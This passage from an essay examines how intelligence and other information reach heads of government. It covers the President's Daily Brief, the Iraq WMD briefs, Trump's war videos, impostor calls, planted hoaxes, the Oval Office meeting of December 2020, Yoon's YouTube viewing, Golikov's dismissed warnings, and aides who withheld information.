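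In Helgerson's account, after Nixon won the 1968 election, the CIA sent the PDB to his secretary in sealed envelopes, which came back unopened. Marshall told Kissinger in 1970 that people widely suspected the president of never reading the PDB. Nixon instead received a morning package of intelligence through Kissinger. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute that objects to the CIA's hold on the PDB today, the CIA director had access to Kissinger but not to Nixon, and Kissinger's staff controlled the assessments that reached the president.

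Ford grew used to daily sessions with a CIA officer as vice president, and he kept them when he succeeded Nixon. George H.W. Bush made the PDB the first business of his day and read it with a CIA officer in the room, along with his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, or Scowcroft's deputy.

Bush's arrangement had two advantages over Nixon's. The CIA officer could see which items interested Bush and which he misunderstood, whereas Nixon's reactions went to Kissinger, who could choose how much to tell the CIA. And because Scowcroft and the officer were both in the room, neither could describe the intelligence to Bush without the other hearing. Kissinger had no such witness, and he was also helping to make policies that intelligence analysts sometimes judged.

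Still, Nixon distrusted the CIA, and an officer sitting opposite him every morning might only have annoyed him. Kissinger's package may even have been better than the PDB, if Marshall was right about how the CIA picked its items. Bush is also an unusually favourable example of personal briefings, because he knew the agency from the inside and enjoyed the sessions. Treverton concludes that presidents get what they want.

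### Who produces the brief in late 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created in 2004 to coordinate the intelligence agencies, produces and delivers the PDB. According to ODNI, all the agencies contribute, the director of national intelligence selects the material, and the Mission Integration directorate, under Trent Maul, assembles the document. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former prosecutor, has been director since August 2026.

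The CIA is still deeply involved in the PDB. Gabbard decided in May 2025 to move the PDB's staff from the CIA to ODNI's buildings, PBS reported. Sanner said at the time that CIA analysts wrote most of the document and that the agency supplied the editors, graphics and technical support. She also worried about practical matters such as how briefers would collect their tablets. A CIA spokeswoman told Reuters in November 2026 that ODNI led the PDB and that the agency "participates fully".

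Clayton's formal power over the PDB may exceed his influence. ODNI had about 2,000 employees when Trump returned to office and little more than half that by July 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Also in July, Lillis, Holmes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was already in effect the president's top intelligence adviser. Clayton did cancel a plan to turn the office of the official who oversees the PDB into a private dining room when he arrived, according to Palmer (2026) in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, citing The New York Times.

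### How doubt gets lost on the way up

Suppose an agent abroad hears from his cousin, a driver, that soldiers have been moving long crates into a hillside. The officer who handles the agent reports that a source with indirect access has described suspicious deliveries. An analyst who knows that the country is buying missile parts writes that the hillside may be a missile store. An editor with room for only 80 words changes this to "probably a missile store", and the headline is "New Missile Site". None of them has lied, and each may feel that he only tidied the prose. But the president can no longer tell that the item depends on what a driver told his cousin.

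In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for the loss of evidence and doubt when people pass on only their conclusions. They pointed out that the recipient then has little means of judging whether a conclusion is right, and mostly has to decide how far to trust the sender. This gives a lot of influence to whoever first turns the evidence into a conclusion, however junior that person is. Some uncertainty absorption is unavoidable and useful, because a president who insisted on assessing all the evidence would have no time for the rest of the job.

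The losses add up across layers. If seven people handle a report in turn and each passes on 90% of what matters in it, the share that survives falls from 90% to 81%, then 73%, 66%, 59%, 53% and finally 48%:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

If each of seven people does a fairly good job and keeps 90% of the information, only about 48% reaches the head of government. An eighth person, such as Kissinger, would reduce that to 43%. For 90% to get through all seven, each would have to keep about 98.5%. A single AI screener replacing all seven would do better if it kept more than 48%, so much depends on how often AI summaries go wrong.

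This calculation is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true figure for any layer, and a good editor sometimes restores what an earlier one cut. The calculation also assumes that each person loses a different tenth of what is left. If all seven would cut the same tenth, the first would remove it, the others would find nothing more to cut, and 90% would reach the president. But the president would then never see the kind of material they all leave out. That is likely to include doubts, since they take up space and make dull headlines.

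Two economists explained why the lost information might be skewed. Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that a large hierarchy has to discard most of what its lowest members know, and that subordinates who want promotion will tend to pass up what pleases their superiors. Anthony Downs developed the point in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), arguing that officials exaggerate information that reflects well on them and play down the rest. If they are right, the missing 52% would contain a disproportionate share of failures. Sanner described herself as the person with an incentive to say unwelcome things, which suggests that a job can be designed to counter this bias, at least at the last layer.

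### The daily briefs on Iraqi weapons

In 2004 George W. Bush appointed a commission, chaired by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out why American intelligence had been so wrong about Iraq's weapons. The commission could read the President's Daily Briefs (PDBs), which outsiders almost never can. It compared them with the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a much longer paper in which the agencies set out their joint conclusions and recorded their disagreements.

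The estimate was badly wrong, but the commission reported in 2005 that the daily briefs were even more misleading. It found them more alarmist and less nuanced, even though the underlying intelligence was not markedly different. Their attention-grabbing headlines and constant repetition gave the impression that many reports confirmed each other, when there were very few sources. In some cases the agencies told senior officials about evidence of a weapons programme but not about later information that cast doubt on it. The commission thought the briefs seemed to be selling intelligence to keep the president interested.

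Repeated reports from one source can make a president far too confident. Suppose he thinks there is a 25% chance that a factory makes weapons, which is odds of one to three. He then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the factory makes weapons as if it doesn't. The odds become even, so he should now think the chance is 50%. Four such reports from independent sources would each multiply the odds by three, bringing them to 27 to one, or about 96%. But if all four came from the same man telling the same story, the president should stay near 50%. If his brief doesn't say where each report came from, he can't tell which estimate is right.

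The commission found no evidence that political pressure had made analysts change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. So a brief can mislead a president badly without any gatekeeper meaning to deceive him. The commission proposed relatively modest remedies. It wanted the new director of national intelligence to oversee the President's Daily Brief and ensure that it represented divergent views fairly.

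The remaining check on the shorter paper is the longer one, an estimate, which has room to mention the driver and his cousin and the agency that doesn't believe them. But according to Reuters, the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments since then had focused on the war with Iran. *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, Drudge Retort's excerpt from the same Reuters story, adds that an ODNI official replied that output was close to its historic trend, and that one US intelligence official said the CIA had started co-writing some assessments again.

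### The two-minute war videos

In the spring of 2025 Gabbard's advisers discussed turning the PDB into a video styled like a Fox News broadcast, according to the NBC report that the White House attacked. A year later Trump was getting a daily video from a different part of the government.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. On 25 March NBC News reported that US military officials had compiled a video for Trump every day of the war, showing the biggest and most successful strikes of the previous 48 hours. It usually lasted about two minutes, and one official described it as clips of "stuff blowing up". Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of 'Stuff Blowing Up'* quotes the passage, which NBC attributed to three current officials and one former official, all unnamed.

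NBC's other claims had thinner support. Two of the current officials and the former one said the videos had added to some Trump allies' worry that he might not be getting, or taking in, the complete picture. According to Common Dreams, a single official said that Trump's information about the war tended to stress American successes and included comparatively little about Iran's actions. According to a second-hand summary of the story by Particle.news, Trump first heard from the media about an Iranian strike that damaged five American refuelling planes in Saudi Arabia.

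Time followed on 2 April with a report that Wiles had worried aides were giving Trump a "rose-colored view" of how Americans felt about the war, according to AlterNet's *Top White House official warns aides against selling Trump 'rose-colored view'*. In mid-March she called a meeting of his closest advisers so that they could give him the bad news, and she urged her colleagues to be "more forthright with the boss", according to The New Republic's *Trump's Top Aide Freaks Out About What Trump's Being Told*. A senior administration official also told Time about the daily videos. This may independently confirm NBC's story, or the official may be one of NBC's sources.

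A book by the reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan describes Wiles as an early sceptic of attacking Iran, according to Jewish Insider's *Susie Wiles emerges as skeptic of Iran attacks in new book* (2026). Her warning could be correct even though she had her own view of the war. But the Time story makes her look good, and people who tell reporters about private meetings often want to make someone look good.

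Joe Kent, a former head of the National Counterterrorism Center, went further and claimed that dissenters had been kept out of the discussions. Kent spoke under his own name, so others can question him about the claim, which they can't do with NBC's unnamed officials. But he wasn't a neutral observer of the administration, because he had fallen out with the FBI's leaders in 2025 over an investigation they thought he should stay out of.

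Administration spokespeople disputed the NBC account on the record, as Mediaite notes, and the White House rejected the suggestion that Trump was getting a narrowed view. The Daily Beast quotes one official who instead defended the video to NBC, saying that "we can't tell him every single thing that happens". That is a sound reason to condense, but it doesn't explain why staff chose to show him the explosions.

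The denials and Kent's accusation are on the record, but nearly everything else comes from anonymous sources. It is still fairly safe to believe the videos exist, because several officials described them and one of them was trying to justify them. It is much less certain that the videos left Trump misinformed. NBC's own sources said he also heard about the war from military and intelligence advisers, foreign leaders and the news. According to Raw Story's *Trump White House split by 'tug-of-war' as insiders panic over Iran fallout*, Reuters reported in mid-March that Treasury and White House economic advisers had warned him that rising petrol prices could quickly erode support for the war, and that Wiles and her deputy James Blair had backed them up. If he received that warning, he wasn't isolated, at least on the politics of the war.

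Trump's public statements don't settle the matter either. On 1 April he told the country that Iran's missiles were "just about used up or beaten". The next day CNN reported, citing unnamed intelligence sources, that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact. A Pentagon spokesman called the report completely wrong. Trump may have believed the videos, or he may equally have known the intelligence and preferred to claim a victory, as leaders at war often do.

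The videos could have steered Trump even if every clip was genuine and he kept all his other sources of information. Two minutes of successful strikes leave out any launcher that the bombs missed. The officers who picked the clips were also, in effect, reporting on their own service's performance, as Downs would have expected. The videos may have made Trump trust other sources, such as newspapers, less. According to The New Republic, officials cited by NBC said the videos left him puzzled and angry that the press was so negative.

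An investigator with the right clearances could test this as the 2005 commission tested the Iraq briefs, by comparing each day's video with that day's written intelligence. The written intelligence should still exist, because the CIA has traditionally collected every copy of the PDB after use, according to the host of a Brookings (2016) discussion of the brief's history. The comparison would be possible only if someone also kept the videos.

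## Catching false material and hostile persuaders

Nobody has suggested that the clips in Trump's war videos were fake. But leaders receive forgeries, calls from impostors, and visits from people who want a decision before anyone else hears about it. Staff are supposed to catch these without stopping honest people who bring bad news.

### The checks in order

Suppose the prime minister who is about to sign the dam contract gets another letter on Thursday. It bears the name of the ministry's chief geologist, reports that new tests have cleared the site, and urges the prime minister to sign on Friday because the contractor's price expires that night.

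The private secretary should first confirm who sent the letter by calling the geologist on a number he already has, because a forger may well answer the number printed on it. The call takes five minutes, and if she has never heard of the letter, he has caught a forgery without having to read the test results.

If she did write it, he still has to check whether it is true. A real geologist can be mistaken or corrupt, and an anonymous letter can be accurate. He asks for the test results and shows them to the engineer who wrote that the rock leaks.

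Next the secretary asks what the sender wants the prime minister to do. Here the sender wants a signature within a day, which would suit the contractor. Honest people have deadlines too, so this proves nothing by itself, but he can check whether the price really expires on Friday.

The secretary then decides whether to block the letter, delay it or pass it on with a warning. Blocking makes sense for a proven forgery, although the prime minister should still hear that somebody forged a letter about the dam. Delay works when staff can finish checking before the decision is due, but it is dangerous when the letter warns of something imminent. For anything still in doubt, a warning that gives the reason is usually best. A note such as "We haven't been able to reach the geologist" lets the prime minister judge the letter instead of having to trust the secretary's word that it is "unreliable".

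Keeping to this order helps because a phone call takes little effort and usually settles something, whereas staff can mostly only guess at a sender's motives. The checks will also delay some honest letters, and these could easily outnumber the forgeries because forgeries are rare.

### Callers using someone else's name

On 18 September 2023 Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, took a call from a man she believed to be the president of the African Union Commission. The caller was one of the Russian comedians Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexey Stolyarov, who perform as Vovan and Lexus. Meloni told him there was "a lot of fatigue on all sides" over the war in Ukraine, and that she had ideas for handling it but was waiting for the right moment, according to ANSA's *Meloni falls victim to prank call by 2 Russian comedians* (2023).

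The recording appeared online about six weeks later. Il Globo reported that the office of Meloni's diplomatic adviser, Francesco Talò, expressed regret that an impostor had misled it. Talò resigned on 3 November. ANSA's *Meloni's diplomatic advisor quits over Russian prank call* (2023) reports that Meloni complained of "superficiality" in his office and said the careless handling of the call had exposed the nation. Talò was 65 and already due to retire by the end of the year, according to Gulf Today's *Italian PM Meloni diplomatic adviser resigns over prank call fiasco* (2023), so his departure is weak evidence of how seriously the government took the failure.

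Meloni defended her own part by saying that she has to treat a call from her diplomatic adviser's office as genuine. La Voce di New York (2023) quotes her as saying that her government had made at least 80 such calls. She had a point, since a prime minister who had to check every caller's identity would hardly need the office. But relying on the office also meant that when it mistakenly approved a caller, it removed whatever suspicion she might have had if the same stranger had rung her directly.

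One known hoax in 80 calls is a failure rate of 1.25%. The true rate could be higher, because these impostors wanted publicity, whereas a spy would have kept the recording secret.

Italian officials played down the damage. In Decode39's *Russian prank call to Meloni highlights Moscow's "desperation", says Rome*, a close aide claims that the call highlighted Meloni's determination to support Ukraine. That seems generous, because she had firmly defended Kyiv's refusal to negotiate in public, but the callers, whom Decode39 describes as reputedly close to Russian intelligence, got her to talk about a way out. If her staff had called the African Union Commission back through its own switchboard, they would probably have ended the hoax before she said anything.

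Staff who know a caller's voice might once have skipped that step. In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with a display name that looked like the official email address of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the State Department, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left at least two of them voicemails in an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

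The State Department warned all its embassies and consulates on 3 July (Fortune, 2025), more than two weeks after the account was created. US authorities suspected that the impostor wanted access to information or accounts, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. ASIS also notes that the display name was not a working email address. Anyone who had sent a message to that address would have had a strong hint that the account was fake.

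Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone. The recipients or their staff may have been careful, or the imitation may have been poor. Someone may also have replied and kept quiet about it.

Someone else had impersonated Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, earlier in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) called the Rubio messages the latest case of people mimicking senior US officials. Wiles was a shrewd choice because anyone who wanted to reach the president had a reason to answer her quickly and not to annoy her by asking for proof.

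Calling back to verify who is speaking matters more when voices can be imitated well, but it requires an office to make the call. When Trump rang friends on his personal mobile to bypass John Kelly, he also became responsible for checking who was on the line.

### The fake *Time* cover

False material can come from a genuine adviser. In 2017, K.T. McFarland, Trump's deputy national security adviser, gave him a printout that showed a pair of covers from *Time*. The first looked like a 1970s issue predicting an ice age, and the second was a 2008 issue about global warming. Trump was soon angry about the media's hypocrisy. The older cover was an internet hoax, and staff discovered this in time to stop him from tweeting or talking about it, according to the Politico report reproduced in the Benton Institute's *How President Trump gets his fake news*.

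Politico attributed the story to four unnamed White House officials. The story is probably true, because another official defended the printout instead of denying it. That official conceded that the cover was fake but said that people in the 1970s had predicted an ice age and "the broader point I think was accurate" (quoted in The Week's *Trump's own staffers are reportedly feeding him 'fake news'*). If the broader point was accurate, McFarland could have found a real article that made it.

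RenewEconomy's *Trump's staff reportedly feeding him internet hoaxes on climate* says a *Time* writer had exposed the hoax in 2013, so a short search would have uncovered it. But the staff searched only after Trump had read the printout. This was a near miss because they prevented an embarrassing tweet, though they may not have done much about his anger.

Other material is harder to check. Talking Points Memo describes another of Politico's cases, in which the conspiracy theorist Charles C. Johnson alleged, without evidence, that the deputy chief of staff Katie Walsh was behind multiple leaks. Trump read the article and began asking staff about her. Staff can't look up whether a colleague is leaking, and a denial may sound like what a leaker would say. They could still have noticed the lack of evidence and that somebody who wanted Walsh gone would gain from showing Trump the article. Walsh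 later left the White House, though not necessarily because of the article.

Politico found four cases of people giving Trump reading material to further their own agendas. Only two involved fake or unproven claims, so a fact-checker would have let the other two through.

Reince Priebus, then chief of staff, told senior staff to stop slipping things to the president. According to Gilmour's *Trump staffers reportedly keep feeding the president fake news*, Priebus also tried to introduce a system for submitting papers, partly because the law requires the White House to keep presidential records. A record of who submitted what would also have helped with hoaxes, because people check more carefully when a colleague can trace a mistake to them. News articles did not formally come under the staff secretary's control until Kelly's memos that August.

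### The Oval Office on 18 December 2020

By December 2020 Trump had lost the presidential election, and his attorney general, William Barr, had told him that the claims about manipulated voting machines were nonsense. On the evening of the 18th, three people came to the White House to persuade him otherwise. They were Sidney Powell, who had worked for him as a lawyer; Michael Flynn, his former national security adviser; and Patrick Byrne, the former head of the retailer Overstock.

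They wanted an executive order that outside advisers had drafted two days earlier over lunch at the Trump International Hotel. It told the defence secretary to seize voting machines, "effective immediately", and provided for a special counsel who could bring criminal charges. The plan was to appoint Powell to that post. These details come from a hearing of the House committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, transcribed in CNN's *1/6 Committee Details Trump's Refusal to Accept Election Results* (2022).

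The visitors had no appointment and got in through a junior member of staff, whom the blog emptywheel (2022) identifies as Garrett Ziegler, an aide to the trade adviser Peter Navarro. Powell testified that they had probably no more than 10 or 15 minutes with Trump before his own staff arrived. Pat Cipollone, the White House counsel, didn't recognise Byrne and began by asking who he was. The official screening had failed completely, and the check that did work depended on a colleague noticing the visitors and telephoning Cipollone.

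Cipollone, the White House lawyer Eric Herschmann and the staff secretary, Derek Lyons, then argued with the visitors in a meeting that lasted more than six hours, and kept asking them for evidence. Cipollone recalled the visitors saying that he should already know it, or that they would have it later. When Powell said that the judges who had ruled against them were corrupt, Herschmann asked whether she meant all of them, including Trump's appointees.

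The lawyers' arrival seems to have stopped Trump's spoken decision from becoming official. Powell testified that Trump named her special counsel that night and granted her a security clearance. Cipollone thought that nobody is appointed until the paperwork is done, and nobody did the paperwork. The House January 6 Select Committee's *Executive Summary* concludes that Trump apparently offered her the post, that the White House lawyers vehemently opposed it, and that the appointment never became formal. The defence secretary did not seize any voting machines.

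The lawyers may have prevented less than this suggests. Trump had already raised seizing voting machines with Barr, who refused, and the next official might have refused as well. The lawyers also failed to change his mind about the election. At 1:42 in the morning, soon after the visitors had left, he tweeted an invitation to his supporters to join a protest in Washington on 6 January, which he promised would "be wild". The House January 6 Select Committee's *Be There, Will Be Wild!* traces extremist groups' planning for the day to that tweet. Trump could send it from his phone without anyone's help, whereas seizing voting machines required an order, a defence secretary and probably a lawyer.

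Powell had a fair complaint. She said that Trump was very interested in Executive Order 13848, which covers foreign interference in elections, and that apparently nobody else had bothered to tell him about it. Lyons thought it sounded right that Trump had complained that his lawyers offered no solutions while Powell did. Staff who only say no make an outsider with a plan more attractive, even when the plan is terrible. Trump's staff could have told him about the order and explained why it didn't apply.

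It is also doubtful that Trump was manipulated. Jamie Raskin, a Democrat on the committee, argued that Trump had watched for hours as his own lawyers demolished the claims. At the same hearing, Liz Cheney, the committee's Republican vice chair, rejected the defence that outsiders had led him astray (New England Public Media, 2022). In a report published by the U.S. House of Representatives, House Republicans later accused the committee of using "uncorroborated, cherry-picked evidence". That accusation is a reason for caution about what Trump believed, but it matters less for how the visitors got in or what the lawyers did, because Powell and the lawyers described much of that themselves.

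The lawyers had to argue with Powell in front of the president, but Jeffrey Rosen, the acting attorney general, was able to address Jeffrey Clark's suspicions earlier. Clark, a Justice Department official, wanted to tell Georgia and other states that the department had doubts about the election, and he suspected foreign interference with voting machines. Rosen reluctantly let him have a classified intelligence briefing, reasoning that if Clark was going to talk to Trump anyway, he should hear the facts first. Clark admitted that nothing in the briefing supported his suspicion and dropped that claim.

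He kept pressing for the letter, and Trump offered him Rosen's job. On 3 January Trump withdrew the offer after officials told him that the department's entire leadership would resign. Better information had removed one false claim, but it took the threat of resignations to stop the appointment. The next day Trump met Mike Pence, the vice president, about overturning the result. The committee had testimony suggesting that Trump purposely kept Cipollone out of the room, apparently because he had learned to avoid him.

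### President Yoon's YouTube channels

In South Korea, the material reached the leader without going through anyone else. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and critics blamed conservative YouTube channels, whose hosts claimed that fraud had corrupted the country's elections. The critics are right only if Yoon watched the videos, believed them and acted because of them.

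Yoon probably did watch conservative YouTube channels. The Asia Business Daily describes him as known to watch them often, although one of its witnesses is a YouTuber, Lee Bong-gyu, who boasted that Yoon watched his channel even while sleeping. In another Asia Business Daily report, Cheon Ha-ram, a politician who had left Yoon's party, said he thought Yoon credited YouTubers with his election victory and relied on them more as his approval ratings fell, because they still praised him. Cheon was an opponent by then, but his account is plausible. If he is right, Yoon chose the videos partly because they fit his existing opinions, so his opinions and the videos influenced each other.

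The best evidence that Yoon believed the election fraud theories is that he sent hundreds of soldiers to the headquarters of the National Election Commission and two related sites. Some entered a room containing the commission's server and inspected it, according to The Korea Times (2024). He would have had little reason to have the server inspected if he thought the theories were nonsense, unless he merely wanted a pretext. People close to him also began to describe him as obsessed with election fraud.

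His own explanation is less useful, because he gave it when parliament was about to vote on impeaching him and he needed supporters. On 12 December he named suspected election fraud as one of his reasons and said he had told the defence minister to inspect the commission's computers. The Associated Press's *YouTube election fraud conspiracy theories fuel impeached South Korean president* (2025) found the same theories driving the crowds who defended him. Ko Sung-kook, who had been making such claims to 1.1 million subscribers, told Reuters in a story carried by BusinessWorld that he hoped Yoon would listen attentively to YouTubers.

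The claim that the videos caused martial law is much weaker, because Yoon had another motive. The opposition controlled parliament, had often blocked his government's bills and had moved to impeach many of his allies. The criminal court that tried him found that he intended to paralyse parliament (Verfassungsblog, 2026), and soldiers went to parliament too. His final statement to the Constitutional Court concentrated on North Korean espionage and named the main opposition party 48 times in 77 pages, according to NK News. However, he included the election commission among the institutions he said Pyongyang had infiltrated. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, a scholarly article, gives weight to the fraud theories but also to Yoon's work with academics who seek to justify the country's past military dictators.

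The videos very probably help explain why soldiers went to the election commission, but not why they went to parliament. Yoon might well have declared martial law even if he had never opened YouTube. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2026, a ruling his lawyers called politically motivated (Choi and Lee, 2026, *Ousted Korean President Yoon Sentenced to Life Over Martial Law*).

Yoon's staff could not have blocked the videos without taking away his phone. They could have asked someone he trusted to go through the fraud claims with him, one by one, and suggested a lawful way to investigate whatever was left. When the Constitutional Court removed him, it similarly held that he should have pursued his suspicions by political and judicial means, according to The Korea Times (2025). Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's party and once his confidant, warned conservatives against sympathising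 with conspiracy theorists, but only as he resigned, after parliament had impeached Yoon.

### The warnings Golikov dismissed

Staff who are determined not to be fooled can also reject the truth. In July 1940 Joseph Stalin dismissed Ivan Proskurov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, who had refused to give way to pressure for better news, and replaced him with Filipp Golikov. Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union before defeating Britain. Golikov supported that belief by rejecting warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation, according to a HistoryNet review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*.

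Some of the warnings were accurate. Vasily Tupikov, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin, confirmed that large numbers of German troops were moving from west to east. According to the Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness*, the Soviet military mission in Bucharest reported on 26 March 1941 that the Romanian general staff expected Germany to attack Ukraine in two or three months. Germany invaded on 22 June, just under three months later.

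Golikov had some reason to be suspicious. The Germans were running a deception, and some Soviet intelligence stations in Eastern Europe sent Moscow false reports. Britain was at war with Germany and would have welcomed the Soviet Union joining the war, so anyone who asked what the British wanted Stalin to do would have had cause for alarm.

But people often have a motive for saying things that are true. Britain would have wanted Stalin to expect an invasion whether or not one was coming, so its motive was a reason to check the warning, not to reject it. Stalin could have checked it against reports from Tupikov, a Soviet officer, and against army movements, which are much harder to fake than a rumour.

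Golikov also suspected only one side of deception. He relied on reports from officers who had picked up German disinformation and dismissed all talk of invasion as "English propaganda". He therefore made both possible errors, raising a false alarm about the true warnings and missing the German deception. Golikov's label made reports from Berlin and Bucharest look like one foreign trick, whereas the American briefs on Iraq had made a few sources look like many.

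He had an obvious reason to do this, since Proskurov's dismissal had given him his job. A colleague could have tested his judgment by asking him to write down in advance how many German divisions on the border would change his mind, but understandably, nobody in Stalin's government would have wanted to ask.

Golikov does not deserve all the blame, because Stalin had other sources. On 16 June, a separate Soviet intelligence directorate received an urgent message from Berlin that Hitler had decided to attack on the 22nd. Its chief recalled, in the Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), that he trusted the report because he knew the man behind it well, and that Stalin summoned him for one o'clock the next afternoon. He was writing after the war, so he may have remembered the predicted date as more exact than it was. Still, Stalin had several days to act on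 a serious warning from outside Golikov's service. He did not believe it, and by then Golikov had spent eleven months giving him an explanation for any warning of this kind.

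## Withholding information for the leader's or the country's good

Golikov told Stalin that true warnings were false. Other aides have withheld information they knew to be true and important, and said afterwards that they were protecting the leader or the country. Some distrusted the leader's judgement, some wanted him to be able to say he hadn't known, some felt bound by secrecy rules, and some thought he was too ill to cope.

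### Distrust of the leader's judgement

In September 2017 Gary Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser, saw a draft letter on the president's desk that would have ended the free trade agreement with South Korea. According to *Fear* (2018), by the *Washington Post* journalist Bob Woodward, he took it. He reportedly told an associate that he had to protect the country and that Trump was "never going to see that document" (The Hill, *CNN publishes letter that Woodward reports was taken from Trump’s desk*).

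Cohn put the letter in a folder marked "KEEP", and Trump never noticed it was gone, according to WDEF's *Top takeaways from “Fear,” journalist Bob Woodward’s new book*. The letter had reached the desk through "an unknown channel" rather than through Rob Porter, the staff secretary. Porter then found that there were several copies, and the book says he and Cohn removed them all.

Cohn feared that ending the trade agreement would put a secret intelligence operation in South Korea at risk. The operation could detect a North Korean missile launch within seven seconds, compared with 15 minutes from Alaska, according to South China Morning Post's *Aides ‘appalled’ by Donald Trump’s ignorance on Korea stole letter*. He may have been right, but South Korea would have had to respond to a trade dispute by closing an operation that also helped protect it from its most dangerous neighbour. In any case,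 the president was entitled to weigh that risk himself once somebody had explained it to him.

Trump called the story "phony". CNN (2018) published the letter, which is good evidence that somebody drafted it, but not that anybody took it. Al Arabiya's *Key Woodward sources criticize Trump depiction in book Fear* (2018) reports Cohn's statement that the book "does not accurately portray my experience at the White House", which does not rule out that he took the letter. Woodward defended his method in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2018), saying that he could establish what had happened in almost microscopic detail.

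Porter objected more specifically that people who spoke of stolen papers misunderstood how the White House reviews documents. He had a point, because John Kelly's memos, then about two weeks old, required everything for the president to go through Porter first. He was therefore entitled to remove a letter from the desk if it had bypassed him, and to circulate it for comment. But after a review, the paper is supposed to go back to the president with the objections attached. If Cohn really meant Trump never to see the letter, he was withholding it rather than screening it.

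The same aides had tried arguing with Trump a month before. In August he decided to leave the World Trade Organization, the South Korean agreement and Nafta, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. Cohn and Porter brought in Kelly to change his mind, and the secretaries of state and defence soon joined in, according to Bloomberg's *Woodward Writes Trump Trade Plans Tempered by Cohn and Mnuchin*. Trump didn't go through with it. He later renegotiated the Korean agreement and signed a revised version in September 2018. It is impossible to tell how much the arguments and the missing letter each contributed to that outcome.

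Nobody has shown that removing the letter did any direct harm. But once Trump heard about the book, he had reason to wonder what else his staff had taken from his desk. Woodward called such conduct "no less than an administrative coup d'etat", according to Publishers Weekly's *Fear*.

In a milder case from Trump's second term, aides kept him out of the room where they were following a military rescue because they believed his impatience wouldn't help, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima (2026). On Good Friday 2026 he had learned that Iran had shot down an American jet and that two airmen were missing. He screamed at aides for hours and demanded that the military rescue the airmen immediately. During the rescue, aides telephoned him at important moments. Vice President JD Vance called in from Camp David and Susie Wiles from Florida, and they heard almost minute by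 minute how the rescue planes got stuck in the sand. Late on Saturday Trump learned that the second airman was safe.

The explanation about Trump's impatience comes from one unnamed official. The Times of Israel's *Trump managing Iran war based on conflicting caprices that blindside his aides* (2026) repeats the Journal's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. If the explanation is accurate, the aides withheld running updates, but not the essential facts, for about a day. The Journal doesn't establish whether Trump had agreed to this.

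The arrangement did no known harm, but it could have. If the stranded planes had required a second, more dangerous mission, Trump might have had to approve it while knowing less about the situation than anyone else on the call. Staff were also showing him daily clips of successful strikes, so watching an operation go wrong might have done him good.

### Deniability

Deniability is a leader's ability to say he didn't know about something. An aide can make the denial true by keeping the leader ignorant.

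In 1986 Ronald Reagan's administration was secretly selling arms to Iran. Oliver North, who worked for the National Security Council, arranged for some of the profits to go to the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel group, although Congress had restricted government funding for them. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, approved the diversion and didn't tell Reagan. He told Congress in July 1987 that he wanted to "provide some future deniability for the President if it ever leaked out". He also said he was sure Reagan would have agreed.

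The secret lasted about nine months. Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, knew, as did North's business partners. North said that CIA director William Casey knew too. In November, Attorney General Edwin Meese sent assistants to look through North's files, where they found a memo describing the diversion. Meese announced the diversion three days later, on 25 November. Poindexter resigned and Reagan dismissed North.

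Poindexter had also misled the people below him. North testified that he had sent up memos seeking the president's approval and had assumed the president gave it. An aide who secretly stops a request from reaching the leader has to let the person who sent it believe that the leader answered.

The congressional committees that investigated the affair found that about $3.8 million of some $16 million in profits had reached the Contras. The political damage outweighed that gain. Reagan's approval rating fell from 67% to 46% in a month in a New York Times/CBS poll, though the arms sales explain part of the fall. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel, couldn't prove that Reagan had known about the diversion, so the deniability worked in a narrow legal sense. It didn't protect his reputation, because the committees concluded that if he hadn't known what his advisers were doing, he should have.

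In a televised speech in August 1987, Reagan said that "no President should ever be protected from the truth", and that he had had the right and the obligation to make the decision himself. By then it was in his interest to say so. But Poindexter's defence depended on knowing what Reagan wanted, and Reagan said Poindexter had got that wrong.

The Australian case is less clear, because nobody has admitted to a plan. On 7 October 2001, soon after the prime minister, John Howard, called an election, the navy intercepted a boat carrying 223 asylum seekers. A garbled telephone report led to a claim that passengers had thrown children into the sea, and the immigration minister, Philip Ruddock, repeated it to reporters the same day. On 10 October the defence minister, Peter Reith, released photographs of people in the water as proof. The photographs showed sailors rescuing passengers after the boat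 sank on the 8th.

Within days, naval officers had established that nobody had thrown any children overboard. The Senate's Select Committee on a Certain Maritime Incident, which had an opposition majority, investigated in 2002 why the public didn't hear this before voting on 10 November. It found that several officers and officials had passed doubts to Reith or his staff. On 7 November Angus Houston, the acting head of the defence force, told Reith directly that there was no evidence for the claim. Reith didn't correct the claim, and the committee concluded that he had deceived the public.

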